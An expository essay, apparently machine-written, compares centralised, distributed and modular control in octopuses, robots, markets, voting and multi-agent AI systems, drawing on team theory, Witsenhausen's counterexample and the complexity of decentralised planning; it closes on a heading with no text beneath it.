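# Centralised, distributed and modular control: effects on intelligence, coordination and controllability in animals and AI systems

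## What centralised, distributed and modular control mean

Under centralised control, one decision-maker in an animal, computer program or organisation receives the information and issues the commands that the parts carry out. Under distributed control, the parts choose their own actions from local information and the messages they exchange. "Decentralised" is a common synonym for "distributed", though some engineers distinguish the two. Biologists, roboticists and economists have long disagreed about which arrangement makes a system more capable. AI developers now face the same choice when they build a system from many cooperating programs, along with the question of whether people would find such a network easier or harder to control than a single program.

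Researchers cite the octopus, most of whose neurons are in its arms, as evidence for both distributed and centralised control. Sivitilli, Smith and Gire (2022), in *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*, present it as a model of distributed control, because planning every bend of eight boneless arms from one centre looks computationally intractable. Tamar Gutnick draws nearly the opposite lesson from training octopuses to find food by pushing a single arm into an opaque maze. They could solve the maze with an arm they had not used in it before, so the learning had to be in the brain. She speaks of "one brain and eight very clever arms" in *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?*, an article from OIST, the Okinawa institute where she did the work.

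These accounts hardly conflict on the facts. Sivitilli and colleagues also say the brain makes decisions, and Gutnick gives the arms a large role. They differ over which part of the arrangement should be called control. The same question arises in engineering. New Atlas' *Octopus-like robo-arm thinks with its suckers to explore the ocean floor* describes a soft robotic arm from the Italian Institute of Technology whose ten suckers each start to grip as soon as they touch something. One of the designers says the arm does not rely on centralised control. Yet it has a second layer that is a centre by the definition above. This layer collects data from all the suckers, takes about four seconds to work out where the object is, and then decides how the whole arm should curl, overriding individual suckers if necessary.

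Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) complain in *Defining Decentralization* that computer scientists have no agreed definition of decentralisation either. Their main example is federated learning, a way of training an AI model in which many devices each learn from their own data and send updates to a central server, which merges them. People call this decentralised because the data never leave the devices. But every update passes through one server, and in Paul Baran's classification of communication networks, a star with one hub is centralised. Szeląg and colleagues conclude that calling a system decentralised means little without saying what about it is decentralised, such as its ownership or authority.

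### Four properties that come apart

Four things matter for questions about intelligence and control: where the information is, where decisions happen, how strongly the parts interact, and whether the parts have their own goals.

Federated learning separates information from decisions, since the data stay local while one server merges the model updates. Economists drew the same distinction decades earlier in the theory of teams. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as a number of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different things and may act on different information. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) analyses one arrangement in which a manager with full information divides resources among many processes, and the person running each process then makes a further decision knowing only the local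 facts. The organisation is centralised in how it allocates resources but decentralised in how it runs each process.

Coupling, or how strongly the parts interact, is a separate matter. Parts are strongly coupled when the best action for one depends heavily on the state or actions of the others. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (Moeller and Krishnamachari, 2026) illustrates this with the problem of estimating the current average of two sensors, whose independent readings fluctuate around zero with variance σ². Using one sensor's current reading leaves a mean squared error of σ²/4, because half of the average is missing. Using both readings from τ seconds ago leaves an error of (σ²/2)(1 − e^(−2τ/T)), where the coherence time T measures how slowly the signals change. Once τ exceeds about 0.35T, the single current reading gives a more accurate estimate than the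 two delayed ones.

Now let *n* agents share a cost. Each pays for its own action at a rate *q*, and all of them pay a penalty of strength γ that depends on the sum of their actions, as users of one common resource might. If each agent sees only its own current state, the fraction of the loss from acting blindly that remains is

η = γ²(n − 1) / [(q + γ)(q + γ(n − 1))],

and a delayed view of everything beats the fresh local view as long as the delay is shorter than (T/2) ln[1/(1 − η)]. With γ at zero the agents don't affect one another, η is zero, and waiting for the global view is pointless. Put in ten agents with *q* = 1, and the tolerable delay is about 0.3T when γ is 1 and about 1.15T when γ is 10. The two cases offer the same choice of information, the same agents decide, and they share the same objective. Only the coupling has changed, and with it the answer. (The model does make the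 choice starker than it often is. Its agents can't keep a fresh local reading and add an old global report to it, which many real systems could do, and their actions have no effect on what happens next.)

Discussions most often leave out the property of goals. Here, a part has goals of its own if it would pursue something at the expense of the whole. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* uses the phrase "vertical conflicts" for such clashes, for example between a team in a company and the company itself. Radner's teams exclude these conflicts by definition. The way parts communicate doesn't establish what their goals are, and a system that runs on prices need not consist of rivals. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, studied "price" and "demand" messages as ways to share out resources inside a team whose members all want the same thing.

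### Modules, hierarchies and agents

A module is a part whose internal connections are much stronger than its connections to the rest of the system. Modular control divides control among such parts, with or without a central controller above them. In Popular Science's *Why every arm of an octopus moves*, the neuroscientist Cassady Olson describes the segments of the arm's nerve cord as "repeated processing units", which makes the octopus an example of modular control as well. Herbert Simon used the term near-decomposability for systems whose parts interact weakly enough to treat as almost independent in the short run.

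In a hierarchy, some parts direct others. *Research and Education Towards Smart and Sustainable World* (2020) describes the usual engineering version, in which sensing results travel up, actions travel down, and each level sets goals for the one below it, with slower feedback loops towards the top. How much the lower levels decide for themselves can vary widely. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), for instance, recommends that robots have local controllers to handle movement and centralised systems above to coordinate them. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats the distribution of decision-making power as one of five design axes, and finds that many working systems combine centralised and distributed control.

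The AI systems in this debate are built from neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units. Each unit adds up weighted numbers from other units and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training examples or earn a high score. In a mixture-of-experts network, a small component called a router sends each piece of input to a few of the network's many sub-networks, which are called experts.

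A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, and a language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) formalises this loop. At each step, the agent uses its current context to reason, call a tool such as a search engine, or check its earlier steps, then adds the output to the context. It repeats this until it meets a stopping condition. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as a single agent if one model does all of this in one sequential loop, even when the model criticises its own work.

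A sub-agent is an agent that works on part of a larger system's task. An orchestrator is an agent that divides the task, assigns the pieces and combines the results. In the systems that *InconLens* (2026) examines, the orchestrator also monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. A network of sub-agents is a group of many agents that communicate and act together, with or without an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues sort teams by who can send messages to whom. Agents may work in isolation and have their outputs pooled, report to an orchestrator, talk freely among themselves, or report to an orchestrator while also exchanging some messages directly.

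The names "swarm" and "hive mind" can suggest more unity than there is. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Newport describes the ordinary "agent swarm" of coding tools as one main loop that hands sub-steps to secondary loops, and would rather call it a prompt management strategy. A collection of agents is also not automatically one larger agent. *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue about when a collection counts as an agent, gives a crowd in a shopping mall as an example that likely doesn't.

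### Five systems on the four properties

| System | Location of information | Location of decisions | Interaction between parts | Separate goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus | Mostly in the arms; some reaches the brain | Brain chooses the general action, arms work out the details | Strong within an arm, weaker between arm and brain | No |
| Bee swarm choosing a nest site | Scattered among the scouts | Among the scouts, with no leader | Brief signals between individuals, though all must end up at one site | Hardly any |
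| Mixture-of-experts network | Shared; experts receive signals from the same earlier layers | Router picks the experts for each piece of input | Strong; the network combines the experts' outputs and trains them together | No |
| Orchestrator with sub-agents | Overview with the orchestrator, detail with each sub-agent | Orchestrator divides the task, sub-agents choose their own steps | Usually weak; messages pass through the orchestrator | Not by design |
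| Market | Scattered among buyers and sellers | Each buyer and seller | Through prices; weak or strong | Yes |

The bee swarm and the market match on information and decisions, but a worker bee gains almost nothing unless her colony does, while a trader can profit from someone else's loss. The mixture-of-experts network and the orchestrator each have one component that assigns work, but the network merges its experts' outputs within every layer that uses them, while the orchestrator's sub-agents can run for long stretches without exchanging anything. Neither the octopus nor the mixture-of-experts network has parts with rival aims, but information is scattered in the octopus and shared in the network. So a system's entry in one column doesn't determine its entries in the others. Five cases can't show that every combination is possible, and some may well be rare.

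Two entries in the table are less certain than they look. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* reports evidence that the brain's motor commands are global, going to several arms at once, and *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System* traces the control of arms and suckers to both the arm's own nerves and motor centres in the brain. How the arm's nerves and the brain divide this control is not settled. For the sub-agents, we can claim only "not by design". Whether they actually pursue what they should is a question of alignment, meaning how far a system's behaviour matches the goals and rules its developers or users intend.

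### What it would mean for a design to help

Someone who claims that distributed control helps might mean that it produces better results. For AI systems a fair test needs matched compute, a comparison in which each design may use the same amount of computation, because otherwise a team may win merely by spending more. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum total number of reasoning rounds, so each member of a team got fewer rounds than an agent working alone. But the claim could equally be about speed, or about survival when something breaks. It could be about coordination, which means choosing actions that fit one another, whether or not anyone directs them. (Kim and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the strategic direction of agents' activities.)

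A design can do better on one of these and worse on another. In *Learning to crawl*, Gagliardi and Seminara (2025) simulated a crawler loosely inspired by the octopus: a row of suckers joined by springs, with a fixed wave of contraction running along it. The crawler controls only which suckers grip, and it learns by trial and error, with forward speed as the reward. When each sucker learned separately, sensing only whether the springs beside it were stretched or compressed, the crawler moved slowly and in jerks. A single controller that sensed every spring and set every sucker moved it faster and coped better when suckers failed.

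Central control required much more computation. A sucker that controls itself needs a table of eight values, one for each combination of its four states and two actions. A central controller needs a value for every combination of spring states and sucker actions, which is about eight million values for twelve suckers and eleven springs. Each extra sucker multiplies that number by four. Using a few control centres, each in charge of a group of neighbouring suckers, gave nearly the best speed and robustness with a limited increase in computation.

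The result on robustness is a bit surprising, since engineers usually count survival of damage in favour of distributed control. *Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and information flow* (2011) makes the standard case that a failure somewhere in a centralised system is likely to affect all of it, while a decentralised system handles failure more easily. Both can be right, because Gagliardi and Seminara disabled suckers but left the controller intact. A central controller with information about the whole body is well placed to work around a disabled sucker, but is much less help if the controller itself fails.

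Controllability is how far an overseer outside the system can observe, predict, direct and stop it. Control theory uses the term more narrowly, for whether inputs can steer a system from any state to any other. A network might do excellent work and still be hard to control, and checking its members one at a time won't show whether it is controllable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group may lack safety properties that each member has, including corrigibility, which is roughly a readiness to accept correction.

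People who weigh these measures tend towards one of three views. Some hold that distributed control helps because the parts have fresher information than a centre could collect and can act on it without waiting. Others hold that intelligent action needs central integration because parts with only local information will miss how their choices affect one another. A third group holds that the right division of control depends on the task. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) observes that, in language-model teams, choosing a centralised or decentralised regime still leaves open how much to delegate for a given task.

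## The case for leaving decisions to the parts

The arguments for distributed control come from robotics, economics and voting theory. They are fairly independent, so someone could, for example, reject the argument about computation and still accept the one about delay. Each faces an objection that limits its scope.

### The size of the problem

Suppose an arm has 10 segments and each segment can take one of 5 positions. The arm then has 5^10 configurations, or about 9.8 million. Eight such arms together have 5^80, or roughly 8 × 10^55, and a controller that checked a billion of these every second would need more than 10^39 years to check them all. If each segment picks its own position instead, the animal makes 80 choices with 5 options each, and checking every option takes 400 evaluations.

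Obstacles make the central planner's job harder still. Sivitilli and colleagues point out that even a flat table top becomes a very complicated boundary when a planner describes it in joint positions. They suggest that the octopus avoids this problem by touching things. When a sucker touches a rock, it recruits neighbouring suckers to bend towards the point of contact, and the rock then rules out most of the shapes the arm could take.

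But the saving is real only where each part's best choice barely depends on what the others choose. Suppose two neighbouring segments have to bend the same way to get round a rock. Bending left together scores 10, bending right together scores 8, and bending in different directions scores 0. If both bend right, a segment that switched alone would lower the score to 0, so neither switches. They can reach 10 only by switching together. Placing the tip of an arm at an exact point is also hard to do through local choices, because the tip's position depends on every segment.

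A central planner also has less work to do than the number of configurations suggests, because it doesn't need to check them all. Suppose each segment's best position depends only on its immediate neighbours. The planner can then work along the arm from one end, keeping for each position of the current segment only the best arrangement of the segments before it. This method, called dynamic programming, takes 25 comparisons for each neighbouring pair, or 225 for the whole arm, and still finds the best of the 9.8 million configurations.

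Weak interaction makes the problem small, and a centre can exploit it just as the parts can. The count is therefore a good argument against brute-force planning, but a poor one for moving decisions into the arms. The centre still has to collect information from all 80 segments and send 80 commands back, which takes time and needs a channel with enough capacity.

### Delay and bandwidth

Imagine a current that pushes an arm back and forth in a regular wave, sin(ωt). A centre measures the push and sends back an equal and opposite correction, which takes effect after a delay τ. What remains is

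sin(ωt) − sin(ω(t − τ)) = 2 sin(ωτ/2) cos(ωt − ωτ/2),

a push of size 2|sin(ωτ/2)|, where the original had size 1. As the delay grows from zero, the correction stops helping when it reaches a sixth of the wave's period. At half a period it doubles the push, because it arrives just as the current has turned round. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the centre can reduce a push that repeats every second, but it doubles one that repeats every 0.2 seconds. A local reflex that takes 10 milliseconds would greatly reduce both.

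Bandwidth, the amount of information a channel can carry, is a separate limit. According to estimates collected by Sivitilli and colleagues, an octopus has about 18 million sensory neurons in its suckers but only 140 thousand nerve fibres carrying signals from the arms into the brain. In the other direction, 32 thousand fibres carry signals to about 3 million motor neurons, or one fibre for every ninety or so. The brain could hardly give each motor neuron its own instructions, however fast the fibres were.

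Planning adds to the delay caused by signals travelling to and from a central controller. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the problems planning caused for robots that sensed the world, made a complete plan and then carried it out. The world could change while the robot was planning, and if a step went wrong during execution, the robot would continue with the remaining steps. Gat calls one result "running researcher syndrome", in which someone has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop button.

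The main objection is that a centre can predict. If the current really is a regular wave, the centre can learn its rhythm and send each correction early, and the delay stops mattering. The argument therefore applies only to disturbances that are both fast and hard to predict. A centre can also avoid committing itself to a long plan. In model predictive control, a robot plans a sequence of actions, carries out only the first, then senses again and makes a new plan. This costs even more computation than planning once, though faster computers make that cost easier to bear. (They do nothing for the travel time of the signals.)

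Moeller and Krishnamachari's model shows that when agents interact strongly, it can be better to wait for a central controller than to act on faster local information. In the model, an old report on every agent can be more useful than a fresh report on one.

### Knowledge that stays local

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central planning of whole economies. He thought economists had misdescribed the problem by assuming that somebody already has all the relevant facts. In practice, the facts are scattered among people who each know a little. One knows that a machine is idle, another that a warehouse has surplus stock, and another that a ship is about to leave half empty. This argument applies however fast a centre can calculate.

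A planner could ask everyone to report local conditions, but the reports would have to be statistics. Statistics lump together items that differ in location or quality, and a particular decision may depend on exactly those differences. Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" has to make the decision. He allows, however, that a group of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge.

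Hayek also saw that handing over the decision solves only part of the problem, because the man on the spot doesn't know what is happening everywhere else. His answer was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that it now costs more, not whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Suppose one factory earns 100 from each tonne of tin and another earns 140. New demand elsewhere pushes the price from 90 to 120. The first factory stops buying and the second carries on, so tin moves away from the less valuable use without either manager needing to know that the other exists.

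This depends on the price being a good signal. If it is frozen at 90, both factories will keep ordering tin that isn't there, and neither manager's local knowledge will help decide who should give way. Hayek accepts that prices work less well as they become more rigid, although he thinks other terms of a contract will partly adjust instead. Even a flexible price can leave something out. If a smelter can pollute a river for free, tin will be too cheap, and buyers who respond sensibly to its price will use too much.

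Someone could also accept Hayek's point about local knowledge and still want a centre. Hayek was responding to the economist Oskar Lange, who defended a form of market socialism in which a central board sets only prices, raising them where there are shortages and lowering them where there are surpluses. The managers of firms decide what to produce, so the decisions that need local knowledge stay local. But the board would run into the delay problem again for every good whose price it sets.

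Hayek's argument faces a more basic objection outside economics, because an octopus arm or a robot's wheel has no market prices to respond to. Anyone who applies the argument to such a system has to explain what replaces prices.

### Brooks's layered robot

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tried to show that a robot could work without a central controller. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided the robot's abilities into eight levels. Level 0 is avoiding contact with objects, level 1 is wandering, level 2 is exploring and level 3 is making maps. Level 7, the highest, is reasoning about how objects behave and changing plans accordingly. At the time of the paper, Brooks had built levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

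Each level has its own layer of small programs, which send one another short messages and share no memory. Level 0 treats every object the sonar detects as a force that pushes the robot away and is stronger when the object is closer. It adds up the forces and moves the robot if the total is large enough. A separate program stops the robot if something is directly ahead.

Level 1 picks a new random heading about every ten seconds. It combines this heading with the forces that level 0 has calculated, and sends the result down in place of level 0's command. Brooks calls this kind of replacement "suppression", and the whole design the "subsumption architecture". Level 2 looks for an open corridor and replaces the random headings with ones that lead there. Brooks debugged level 0 first and left it unchanged when he added the other levels, so it kept steering the robot away from obstacles whatever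 the higher levels were doing.

The robot spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. Brooks reports no collisions under level 0, though he admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. Higher layers can override lower ones, so the design has a hierarchy, but no single part receives all the information or issues all the commands.

A robot that only reacts can get stuck where a planner would not. Brooks himself describes a case in which faulty sonar readings sometimes made the robot choose a goal on the far side of a wall. As it approached, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out, so level 1 sent no command and the robot stopped. After a few seconds, another program detected that the robot was idle and started looking for a different corridor.

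That rescue works when any corridor will do. To reach the spot behind that particular wall, the robot would have had to move away from its goal for a while. Sivitilli and colleagues give a similar example of a traveller who takes whichever road points most directly at the destination and ends up in a dead end. The traveller could have avoided it by looking ahead on the map.

Gat reports that robots with Brooks's architecture could get around without collisions much faster than rival robots that relied on planning. The most ambitious of them was Herbert, which had to find soda cans in an office and bring them back. Gat knew of no record of Herbert completing the whole task without a mistake, and by 1998 no other robot of this kind had matched its abilities.

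One reason may be that higher layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom can require redesigning every layer above it. Another is the lack of memory. A smooth wall can reflect a sonar pulse away from the robot, so that the wall disappears from its readings. A robot that remembered the wall would be less likely to hit it.

By then, several groups had settled on a compromise with a fast reactive controller, a slow planner, and a third component between them that chooses which reactive behaviour to run. Gat had developed one of these hybrids, so he isn't a neutral judge, though he grants that Herbert had an unusually hard task. Brooks also intended the upper levels of his 1986 design to include maps and plans, so it's a little unfair to treat the design as purely reactive. But he hadn't built those levels, so his robot is good evidence that local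 rules can handle avoiding obstacles and much weaker evidence about anything that needs foresight.

### Errors that cancel

When many parts judge the same question separately, their mistakes can cancel out. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a precise version of this in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters (to avoid ties) choose between two answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same probability *p*, above one half, of being right. Then the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows.

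With eleven voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

The usual objection is that voters are rarely independent. If all eleven copy one voter, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as that voter alone. To model partial copying, we can adapt the opinion-leader model from Boland, Proschan and Tong's *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (1989). In our version, a leader outside the group is right 70% of the time. Each voter copies the leader with some probability, and otherwise makes an independent judgement that is also right 70% of the time.

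Suppose each voter has a 50% chance of copying the leader and otherwise judges independently, with 70% accuracy. When the leader is right, each voter is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and the majority of eleven is right 99.7% of the time. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the majority is right only 14.9% of the time. The leader is right 70% of the time, so the majority is right about 74% of the time overall (0.7 × 0.997 + 0.3 × 0.149).

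| Chance that a voter copies the leader | Majority of eleven is right | Majority of a very large group is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | Nearly always |
| 20% | 88% | Nearly always |
| 50% | 74% | 70% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |

Copying half the time therefore destroys most of the benefit, and a larger group then does slightly worse than eleven voters. Large groups start to reproduce the leader's mistakes once the chance of copying passes 1 − 1/(2*p*), about 29% here, because each voter is then more likely than not to be wrong whenever the leader is wrong. Each voter, taken alone, is still right 70% of the time in every row of the table, so nobody could find the problem by testing the voters one at a time.

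Voters can make the same mistakes without copying one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who vote in secret and never talk to one another may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same faulty method. AI agents that run on the same language model share the same training, which could also lead them to make the same mistakes.

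It's hard to justify both of Condorcet's assumptions at once. If we consider only cases where the shared evidence is the same, the voters' remaining errors might be independent, but in some of those cases the evidence will be misleading and most voters will be wrong. The entry gives a more modest theorem, in which larger groups still do better but their accuracy levels off below 100%. Very roughly, a huge group is right as often as its shared evidence supports the right answer.

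Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that even when votes are correlated, a suitable voting rule still approaches the right answer if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how far their votes move together, becomes small as the group grows. This condition might hold if each voter listens to a few neighbours, but it fails if they all listen to one leader, because adding more voters then doesn't reduce the average covariance.

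I think the theorem also falls short of showing that decisions should be left to the parts. It supports collecting many independent judgements, but something still has to count the votes and act on the result, and a central controller could do that with the readings of eleven sensors. The theorem does count against a centre that relies on a single source.

### Survival of damage

Octopus arms still reach and grip after being cut off from the brain, which gives some support to the common claim that distributed systems survive damage better. Brooks's robot design has a specific mechanism for surviving the loss of a part. A higher layer overrides a lower one only by sending replacement messages, each of which blocks the lower layer's own signal for a fixed time. If the higher layer fails and stops sending messages, the block expires and the lower layer takes over again. The robot may then stop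 exploring, but it will still avoid obstacles.

How much spreading out control helps depends on how many of the controllers the task needs. If each controller has a 5% chance of failing during a job, a system with one controller finishes 95% of the time. A system with ten controllers that fail independently finishes 99.9% of the time if any seven are enough. If the job needs all ten, it finishes only 60% of the time, which makes it much less reliable than the system with one controller.

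A centralised system can also have a backup for its single controller. If the backup is independent and takes over without trouble, the chance of losing both falls to 0.25%. That's nearly as good as the seven-out-of-ten design, with far fewer parts to coordinate.

These figures all hold only if the controllers fail independently, just as Condorcet's theorem requires independent errors. A fault in a shared power supply or a shared software bug can disable ten controllers at once. Brooks's own robot had this weakness. Its layers were separate in the wiring diagram, but most of the processing ran on one computer elsewhere in the laboratory, connected to the robot by radio. If that computer had failed, every layer would have stopped.

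## The case for one centre that sees everything

The case for letting the parts decide is strongest when each part can choose well from what it sees. Supporters of central integration reply that a part's best choice often depends on something only another part can see. A small game shows this problem in isolation.

### Two agents and two bits

Two agents each receive a random bit, 0 or 1, and must each answer with a bit. They win by giving different answers if both received 1, and by giving the same answer otherwise. They can agree on rules beforehand, but they can't communicate once the bits arrive.

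Say the first agent answers a₀ when it receives 0 and a₁ when it receives 1, and the second agent answers b₀ or b₁ in the same way. To win every time, they need

a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁.

The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last one. Any pair of fixed rules therefore loses in at least one of the four equally likely cases, so the agents can win at most 75% of the time. They reach that limit by always answering 0. Tossing coins doesn't help, even if both agents see the results, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones and wins only as often as they do on average. (Physicists call this the CHSH game. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* gives the same limit, and shows that agents who share entangled quantum particles can win about 85% of the time.)

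A centre that sees both bits always wins, but so do two separate agents if one can send the other a single message. The first agent sends its bit to the second and always answers 0. The second then answers 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Since there are still two decision-makers, the loss without a message must have come from the lack of communication.

The best strategy without communication ignores the bits altogether. Each agent's private observation is worth nothing here until one of them passes it on.

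### What a centre gains and what it pays

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory, a general theory of such problems. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) set out its beginnings. The theory is a way to work out which rules the members of a team should follow, given what each of them knows, and how much better the team would do if one of them knew more.

A centre that receives everything the members see can always do at least as well as they do, because it could apply each member's rule to that member's observations and produce the same actions. It can do better if one member's best action depends on what another has seen.

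This argument doesn't count the communication a centre needs. Suppose a win in the two-bit game scores 1 point and each transmitted bit subtracts *c* points. Agents who don't communicate score 0.75 on average. A centre that collects both bits and sends back both answers scores 1 − 4*c*, which is better than not communicating only if *c* is below 1/16. If one agent instead sends a single bit to the other, they score 1 − *c*, which is better than not communicating whenever *c* is below 1/4 and better than using a centre whenever *c* is above zero. The game therefore supports communication much more strongly than it supports a centre. Delay would also count against the centre, as would the loss of local details that Hayek thought reports to the centre would leave out.

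A centre can also help by choosing the rules. Team theorists call a set of rules "person-by-person optimal" if no member can improve the result by changing only their own rule. The two octopus arm segments that both bend right are stuck in this position, scoring 8 when they could have scored 10. A planner who considers both segments together can find the better arrangement, but could do so in advance and leave the segments to carry it out. This supports central planning, but not necessarily central control during the task.

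### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Early team theory assumed that no member's action affects what another member sees. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, list this assumption among the theory's main limitations. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a small problem that shows how much changes without it.

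Two controllers try to bring a number X₀ to zero. The number comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees it exactly and adds U₁, which gives X₁ and costs k²U₁². The second controller sees only Y = X₁ + N, where N is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance 1. It subtracts U₂ free of charge, and the team pays the square of whatever remains, X₂ = X₁ − U₂. The average total cost is

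J = k²E[U₁²] + E[X₂²],

where E stands for the average. The first controller knows the number but pays to move it, while the second can move it for free but doesn't know exactly what it is.

A single controller that remembered X₀ would do nothing at the first step and subtract X₀ at the second, at a total cost of zero.

Problems with linear dynamics, squared costs and normally distributed noise are usually easy for a single controller that remembers everything. Its best action is a fixed multiple of its estimate of the state. It was natural to expect that a team's best rules would also be linear, but Witsenhausen found nonlinear rules that do better. In the classic case, σ is 5 and k is 0.2, so k² is 0.04. The average costs are then:

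| Strategy | Cost of the first move | Cost of what remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controller does nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear rules | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| First controller moves the number to 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| First controller moves it to +5 or −5, whichever is closer | 0.404 | Below 0.001 | 0.404 |
| First controller moves it to the nearest multiple of 7 | 0.163 | 0.023 | 0.186 |
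| One controller that remembers X₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the number starts at 8.3 and the first controller moves it to 7, for a penalty of about 0.07. Noise makes it look like 7.6 to the second controller, which uses the rule to infer that the number is 7 and subtracts exactly that. It makes a mistake only when the noise is larger than 3.5, about once in 2,000 tries. The first controller's action both changes the number and signals its new value to the second controller.

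*The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) describes how Witsenhausen used a rule with two target points. For other values of σ and k, rules with many target points can outperform the best linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor.

Nobody has found the exact best rule for the classic case, and there may be no ordinary formula for it. In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) claim to prove that linear rules are best only when k is above a threshold. For σ = 5, their formula puts the threshold at about 1.98, roughly ten times the classic value of k. They also claim that no formula from a very broad family of well-behaved functions gives the best first move exactly when k is below the threshold.

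Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, study a version of the problem with more controllers. The first still sees the starting number exactly, but each later one sees only a noisy version of the current number. In one three-stage case, they found three local minima, even though they restricted every controller except the last to linear rules. A team that improved its rules a little at a time could easily settle on one that isn't the best.

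Connecting the two controllers with a cable would remove the problem if the cable carried X₀ perfectly and instantly. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) reports that when the cable has limited capacity, rules that signal through the number itself can still beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor.

The counterexample partly supports both sides. A centre with perfect memory does better than any pair of separate controllers, and its best plan is trivial to find. But the comparison again leaves out what it takes to get information to the centre, and the separate controllers can achieve a cost about four-fifths lower than that of the best linear strategy without exchanging messages.

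### How hard it is to plan for several agents

Witsenhausen's problem has only two steps. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) examines how hard planning becomes in general. In its problems, the planner knows how likely each action is to lead to each new state and what reward it brings, and must determine whether some plan earns at least a given total reward within a fixed number of steps.

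The answer depends on what the agents will see when they carry out the plan:

| What the agents see | Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees the whole state | P-complete | A computer can solve the problem in time that grows as a fixed power of its size |
| One agent sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | The memory required grows as a fixed power of the size, but known exact methods can take exponential time |
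| Several agents each see different things | NEXP-complete | Even writing down and checking a proposed plan can take exponential time, and finding one probably takes doubly exponential time |

"Complete" means a problem is among the hardest in its class. For a problem of size 10, an exponential method might take 2^10 steps, or about a thousand, while a doubly exponential one might take 2^1024, a number with more than 300 digits. Mathematicians have proved that no method can solve every problem in the last row in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. They believe the last row is harder than the middle one, but they haven't proved it.

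Two agents are enough to cause this difficulty. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues showed in the 2002 journal version that it remains even if no information about the state is missing, but is split between the two agents' observations.

Planning for a centre is easier, even though a centre has more possible plans to choose from, because it can work out its best action after each sequence of observations separately. In the two-bit game, however, the first agent can't tell whether the second has received a 0 or a 1, so its best answer to a 1 depends on how the second would answer either bit, and the rules for all these situations have to be chosen together.

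Bernstein and colleagues prove their result by encoding a large tiling problem in a small planning problem. The tiling problem is to decide whether square tiles can cover a grid when only some types may sit next to each other. In the planning problem, coin flips pick two squares of the grid. Each agent sees one of them and must name a tile for it. The agents lose a point if their answers couldn't belong to the same valid tiling, for instance because they name different tiles for the same square. Picking two squares from a 1,024 by 1,024 grid takes only 40 coin flips, but the agents can be sure of never losing a point only if their rules for naming tiles produce a valid tiling of all 1,048,576 squares. An agent that saw both squares would only need to name two tiles that fit those positions.

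This result concerns the hardest cases, so it is less clear how much it matters in practice. Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify special classes of team problem whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P. They consider, for example, problems in which one agent's actions don't affect another's state or observations. In the worst case, accepting a plan that is only guaranteed to be close to the best doesn't make the problem easier. But most designers don't need such a guarantee and will use a plan that works well on the tasks they have.

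Exact planning may take exponential time even for a single central agent if it has only partial information. If the task also has no fixed end, no algorithm can solve every case of either the one-agent or the many-agent problem, so the two no longer differ in this respect.

The classification also understates the centre's burden. Each extra agent multiplies the number of joint actions, as each extra segment multiplied the octopus's configurations, and the planner's tables need an entry for every joint action in every state. Because the classification counts these tables as part of the problem's size, a method can be fast by this measure and still far too slow to use.

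All three problems also have a central planner that writes the rules in advance. They differ in who sees what during the task, so the theorem supports pooling the agents' observations as they work. Letting the agents write their own rules would be harder still, and the theorem gives no reason to do so.

### Missing information and conflicting goals

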